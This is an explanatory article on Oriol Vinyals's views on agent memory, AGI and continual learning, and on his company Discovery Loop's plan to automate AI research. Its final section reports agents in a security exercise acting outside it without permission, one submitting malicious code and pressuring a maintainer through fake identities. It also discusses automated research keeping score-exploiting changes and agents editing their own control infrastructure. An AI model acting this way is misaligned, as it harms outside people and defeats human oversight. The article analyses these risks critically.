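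In Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, Vinyals's colleague Kilpatrick, who leads Google's AI Studio for developers, similarly predicted that the current race to build scaffolding would be over in about 12 months. But Google was also running a single scaffold, Antigravity, across many of its products. Even if a model can write its own workflow, someone still has to control its permissions, spending and access to private data. The prediction is more convincing for instructions on how to do a job than for software that limits what a model may do.

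### Why keep memory in files?

An agent that works for weeks has to remember what it has done. In 2024 Vinyals described three kinds of memory: the weights, which hold what a model learned in training; search, which lets it retrieve documents word for word; and the context, which works as a scratchpad for the current task. The context had grown from 1,024 tokens in Gato to millions in Gemini.

None of these automatically stores what an agent learns about a particular person. One option is to train separate weights for each user. Vinyals preferred to give the model a collection of files for each user that it can read and update. According to Unsupervised Learning, he considered this more practical for a service with very many users.

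Giving each user a separate model would take a lot of memory. At two bytes per parameter, a model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes. A company can load one copy and use it to answer many people at once, but not if everyone has a different model. Small sets of add-on weights would take up less space, though the company would still have to train and store one for each user. Another advantage of files is that users can read, correct or delete them. Files also still work when the company replaces the model, which avoids some of the waste that had bothered Vinyals about discarded weights.

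The main weakness is that a memory is useful only if the model finds the right one when it's needed. In the Gemini leaders' conversation published by The Transcript Desk, Kilpatrick complained that models sometimes bring up a friend's birthday party in answer to an unrelated question. One of the leaders said that learning through an updated knowledge base already worked in some cases but wasn't yet good enough for everyone to switch on.

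Many current systems search their memory by turning each document into a list of numbers and fetching the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. In a November 2025 workshop published by AI Engineer, Jack Morris asked whether anyone in the audience was completely satisfied with such a system, and nobody volunteered. An agent with ordinary files can also open folders and search for exact words, but it still has to know what to look for. Files are also better for storing facts than skills. A note can remind an agent which StarCraft strategy failed, but can't easily give it the quick control of units that AlphaStar acquired through training.

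Some companies have therefore made the opposite bet. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram founders Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin say they want everyone to have their own model that is always training. They want a model to recall a company's private data as well as it recalls the capital of France. That could produce deeper knowledge than searching files, but new training can also erase old abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Vinyals has the better argument for names, preferences and project notes, though his approach probably also needs some change to the weights for new skills.

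### What newer agents kept from Gato

Gemini keeps Gato's central idea of using one model for many kinds of data. It takes in text, images, sound and video, and Vinyals still describes actions as one more kind of data. The main change is the order of learning. About 85% of Gato's training mixture was control data, whereas newer agents usually start with a model already trained on huge amounts of text and images, then learn to act.

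*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) tested this approach with a single agent for robot tasks, games and computer screens. An agent trained only by imitation was capable but seldom recovered from its mistakes, so the team added reinforcement learning. The finished agent picked up objects in unfamiliar simulated rooms 83% of the time. It beat a specialist that had access to the simulator's exact data, whereas Gato rarely beat the agents it learned from.

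SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, is closer to what Vinyals described to Fridman. It uses Gemini to follow instructions in 3D games, sees only the screen and acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse. It can carry out tasks in some games it was not trained on, but DeepMind acknowledged that it had a short memory and struggled with long tasks. It also improves by practising on tasks that Gemini sets and scores, and recordings of this practice help train its next version. The new skills end up in the weights, so SIMA 2 supports Vinyals's view of general agents more than his preference for files.

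Robotics has moved away from the single network. Google DeepMind describes Gemini Robotics as a pair of models, one that turns images and instructions into motor commands and another that reasons about the scene and plans. This fits his later emphasis on building a system around a model. Gato had to stay small because one network did everything and had to run fast enough to control a robot in real time, but a separate planner can be larger and slower.

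Google's launch figures for Gemini 3 Pro show rapid progress on computer work. It scored 54.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests whether an agent can complete jobs by typing commands, up from 32.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Vending-Bench 2, where a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, the average final balance rose from $574 to $5,478. These results support his claim that a language model can become a useful agent once it has tools. They provide little evidence about scaffolding, because people designed the test environments and the tools in them.

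His StarCraft test is still a fair measure of what is missing. In 2022 he allowed five to ten years for it, which means between 2027 and 2032. SIMA 2 already follows spoken or written instructions in unfamiliar games. To pass, it would also have to remember advice between matches and play a long strategic game well enough to use that advice.

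## How close does he think AGI is, and how should it be built?

The StarCraft test covers only one ability. In interviews about AGI as a whole, Vinyals has become more confident over the years, and his idea of what would count as AGI has changed.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, Fridman asked whether a machine could ever take over either side of their conversation. Vinyals said that three years earlier he would have answered "we're very far". He had changed his mind because training language models to imitate internet-scale data had put basic knowledge about the world into their weights.

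### Human level, and what lies beyond it

Fridman later asked whether AI would reach human level in Vinyals's lifetime and then go far beyond it. Vinyals was "definitely convinced" that it would reach human level, and thought that going far beyond was possible but "not so clear".

Vinyals reasoned that a model trained to imitate people could plausibly become as capable as they are, but would need reinforcement learning to surpass them. Reinforcement learning requires a reward. Go provides one, and programs have surpassed human players at it. Vinyals wasn't sure that anyone could define a reward for general intelligence, but he expected researchers to try anyway because success might bring "superhuman scientists".

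At the time he pictured AGI mainly as a system with broad abilities, and called it "the real Gato", the last step in the progression that Gato had begun. But he also saw value in specialised methods. He said that predicting the shapes of proteins was so valuable that people should solve it even if the solution was partly specific to proteins. His 2024 conversation on the podcast No Priors also covered AGI timelines and the importance of specialised research.

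By May 2026 he thought AGI was much closer than he had before. On Unsupervised Learning he said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. He added that AGI as he now defines it was fairly close, and that the missing piece might be learning from experience. According to the show's notes, he believes AGI may already be here "in some meaningful sense", while the goalposts keep moving.

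### Has AI advanced, or has the word moved?

The progress has been real, whatever anyone calls it. Seven years before that interview, AlphaStar needed a separate network for each StarCraft race. Gemini uses one network for code, photographs and video, and its context is far longer than the roughly 2,000 words that Vinyals gave as a language model's working memory in 2022.

The claim about his younger self is weaker evidence, because it is a guess about how he would have reacted and nobody can check it. People also tend to picture a distant goal as a few impressive abilities, and notice what they left out only when a machine has them.

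Vinyals has described this happening to another term, "meta-learning", or learning to learn. He told Fridman that in 2019 researchers mostly used it for recognising new kinds of object from a few labelled pictures. Prompting GPT-3 went well beyond that, and Vinyals agreed that this had "expanded what it meant". His next goal for meta-learning was the StarCraft test. Researchers had met the old goal and given its name to a harder one, as has probably happened with AGI.

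However, he had already pointed to this gap in 2022, when he listed experience as something language models lacked and said that the field had no good benchmark for a memory that keeps growing over a lifetime. It is therefore hard to accuse him of adding the requirement just as models were about to meet his standard. But if general intelligence includes learning from experience, a model that can't do so falls short however much it knows, which counts against saying that AGI may already be here.

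A new employee may know less than a language model at first, but after a year she has learned which suppliers deliver late and which of her own habits cause trouble. After a year of the same work, a model with fixed weights retains only what was saved in its notes.

"Fairly close" is also hard to test. Vinyals co-authored a 2022 survey on emergent abilities, tasks at which models do no better than chance until they reach a certain size, when their performance rises sharply. He suggested to Fridman that such tasks may require getting several steps right. Suppose a task has five steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole task about 3% of the time. If its success at each step rises to 90%, it completes the task about 59% of the time. Each step may improve gradually, but anyone who looks only at final answers sees a jump. Vinyals said there was no theory yet to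 predict these jumps, which is a reason to distrust confident dates for AGI, whether early or late.

He was still worried about measurement in 2026. In The Transcript Desk's transcript of the Gemini leaders' conversation, he calls evaluation "incredibly hard". Test questions leak into training data, and scores may not match what users find helpful.

Demis Hassabis was more specific about timing. In April 2026 he estimated that AGI would arrive around 2030, according to Toby's Guide's *Demis Hassabis* (2026), and he named continual learning, long-term reasoning and memory as the unsolved problems. Vinyals's view of what is missing was therefore common among Google DeepMind's leaders. Constantin reported that by August Hassabis was telling staff that AGI felt "close at hand".

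### Learning after training ends

Continual learning means retaining what is learned from experience after training ends. One of the Gemini leaders said in May 2026 that he had expected more progress on it by then. Another estimated that people learn about a thousand times more efficiently than language models, since a person might hear a billion words in a lifetime while a model trains on trillions. A colleague objected that evolution had already "pre-trained" people, and the reply was that the "source code" evolution passes on is quite small.

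Vinyals prefers to keep a model's memories in files, without changing its weights. ContinualSkillBench, which tests whether agents do better when they keep a library of skills learned from earlier tasks, gives this approach mixed support. According to Latent Space's *Jeff, Sanjay, Oriol, and Quoc depart DeepMind; Demis to Chair* (2026), agents benefited from working through tasks in order with the earlier ones still in context, but adding a skill library often did no better than leaving the earlier work there.

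So agents can learn something from experience without any change to their weights, but they can't yet reliably turn a long record into a short, reusable lesson. This matters more the longer an agent works, because months of raw records will eventually exceed any context window.

Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed want the weights themselves to keep changing. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm they have worked on. They are aiming for a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts. If they succeed, Vinyals's files will look like a stopgap, but companies can already use his approach.

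### "A being versus a tool"

Vinyals's remarks on responsibility in the 2022 interview began when Fridman asked at what point a neural network becomes "a being versus a tool". Fridman suggested that the ability to act was the decisive step. Vinyals replied that action was probably necessary for a system to be "more alive", but not sufficient.

A Google engineer had recently claimed that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient. Fridman asked whether Vinyals had ever suspected this of a system, even AlphaStar. "Never, absolutely never," Vinyals said. Work on proteins had left him amazed at the complexity of living things, and a language model seemed simple by comparison. He said that someone with the right software could create one with ten lines of code and a copy of the internet.

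This is a weak argument against machine sentience. Short instructions can produce very complicated results, and evolution works by a simple rule. The ten lines describe how to train the network, not the network that training produces. Vinyals made a stronger point when he said that an intelligent system probably doesn't need consciousness to be useful, to teach people or to learn from them. He also presented his view of sentience as personal and said that nobody should tell others how to feel about these systems.

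Vinyals thought that as language models became products, users would need to understand them and know "what's safe, what's not safe", or the technology would not serve good ends. He welcomed the growing number of conference workshops on safety and ethics, and the groups at DeepMind and elsewhere that brought in people from other fields. He admitted that these questions had not drawn him to research as a student, but he wanted to learn about them. He did not believe the field had started working on them too late.

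When asked whether a world full of intelligent machines frightened him, Vinyals said that digital entities use energy and that there should perhaps be a limit on how many exist. He would be unhappy if they ever outnumbered people. He saw the purpose of AGI as making people more capable, and was most excited about giving knowledge to those who lack access to it. He also said that laboratories with very large computers had a duty to use them responsibly, and compared those computers to a particle accelerator in physics.

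When asked about safety, he supported work on it in general terms, but he did not describe a method of his own or discuss how people might lose control of an advanced system. That is too little to tell how seriously he takes the danger. The question matters more now because his new company aims to have AI do the research that produces better AI.

### How Discovery Loop is meant to work

Recursive self-improvement means that each generation of AI systems helps build a better one. Discovery Loop's plan starts from the same idea, though its home page doesn't use the phrase. Researchers propose an experiment, run it, examine the results and use them to choose the next one. The founders want AI to carry out the whole cycle and run thousands of experiments in parallel.

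The Chinchilla study was a cycle of this kind run by people. In an automated version, an agent might propose a change to a network's design, write the code, train a small model and keep the change if the error falls. Other agents could test different changes at the same time.

Discovery Loop is starting with machine learning and plans to be its own first customer. Machine learning is the easiest field to start with because its experiments run on computers and produce a numerical result, whereas a new medicine needs laboratory work and patients. The founders say their approach should work for any learning loop "with measurable outcomes" in science and engineering, and they hope to move on to medicine, solar energy and clean water.

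Automated improvement already works on a small scale. Latent Space describes an optimiser called GEPA that can rewrite the program code around a language model. On one task, it raised accuracy from 90% to 95% and cut calls to the model by 75%. This was not recursive self-improvement, because GEPA itself did not get better at making the next improvement.

Whether that leads to runaway progress depends on whether the researchers improve faster than the problems get harder. Suppose the first improvement takes 100 days and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. The tenth takes 13 days, and the total never exceeds 500 days, however many follow. If each improvement instead takes 10% longer because the easy ideas have gone, the tenth takes 236 days. Each round may also have a minimum length. If it includes ten days of training that nobody can shorten, progress can't go faster than one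 round every ten days, however clever the system is.

In May 2026, while Vinyals was still at Google, the Gemini leaders predicted that within a year agents would be producing significant parts of Google's models under researchers' guidance. One said that the agents' tools, which were designed for human speed, would become the bottleneck, so an agent might spend 29 and a half days of a 30-day job waiting. According to the transcript, Vinyals thought that keeping a model working on its own for 30 days would take memory systems, continual learning and better hardware. An automated researcher would therefore need the ability that he considers still missing for AGI.

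He named another obstacle when the company launched in August. Constantin quotes him telling Wired that Discovery Loop would focus on how models "come up with new ideas to try", which he did not think they were "super strong at". An agent that only adjusts settings can save researchers a lot of work, but it will stay within the designs people have given it. His co-founder Quoc Le hoped for more and suggested that the company might discover a different transformer architecture, which would be much better evidence that an AI can do research than a long list of small gains.

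Vinyals wrote in his farewell note on leaving Google that Jeff Dean, who had brought him into the company, was now "challenging me to take the next leap". According to Fortune (2026), Dean gave the New York Times a more practical reason, saying that a team outside a public company has room to make decisions that are not purely in its financial interest.

### What the first results show

Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) announced on 2 December that it had raised $1.2 billion. More than 200 individuals invested, including Geoffrey Hinton. The company had 43 people and had run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops" on its models and infrastructure. Dean wrote that, by "various metrics", its people were at least ten times as productive as those he and his colleagues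 had seen elsewhere.

The money shows that investors trust the founders, who had no product when they began. The number of loops is harder to interpret. Dean did not define a loop or say how many led to improvements, how large those were or how much people helped. The total would be five thousand even if every loop had failed. He also didn't name the metrics behind the tenfold figure. A small, experienced team with plenty of computing power and no old products to maintain might be unusually productive even without automated research.

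These figures also don't show whether the process is recursive. To establish that, Discovery Loop would have to show that agents running on its improved system find further improvements faster than agents running on the original one with the same computing power.

### The case for caution

The main safety objection to automating AI research is that it could remove people from where they are most likely to notice problems. An automated process that keeps whatever raises a score will also keep changes that exploit a flaw in the score, the problem Vinyals described in reinforcement learning. The damage from such a flaw may stay within an ordinary product, but a flawed system that does AI research may pass the flaw on to the systems it builds and use flawed tests to approve them.

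Agents have already taken serious steps that nobody approved. Latent Space reports that the UK's AI Security Institute gave AI agents internet access in a cybersecurity exercise. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents acted outside the exercise without permission. One submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the person in charge to accept it. The project rejected the code, and the institute contained the run within about an hour. The testers had switched off some safeguards and the task was hacking, so the rate is weak evidence of how often agents would do this in ordinary research. But the case shows how far an agent may go beyond its instructions when it has a goal and access to outside systems.

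A common reply is that AI can't improve itself overnight because experiments take time, and the waiting that the Gemini leaders described supports this. But slow experiments protect people only if somebody uses the time to check the results, and Discovery Loop is meant to shorten the cycle. Its 5,000 loops since the launch average about 42 a day, or roughly one per current team member. People could still check every result at that rate, but not if thousands of loops were running at once.

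Neither the company's August home page nor Dean's December post sets out a safety policy. As a public benefit corporation, the company has a duty to consider the public good, but that duty doesn't specify which tests a system must pass or who can stop an experiment.

Dean wrote that the company's own infrastructure gives it "complete control" over how agents change code and over when and where experiments run. Engineers could use that control to limit what agents can access and to require human approval for risky changes. But the agents are also working to improve that infrastructure, so a useful safety policy would have to state which parts of it they may never change on their own.
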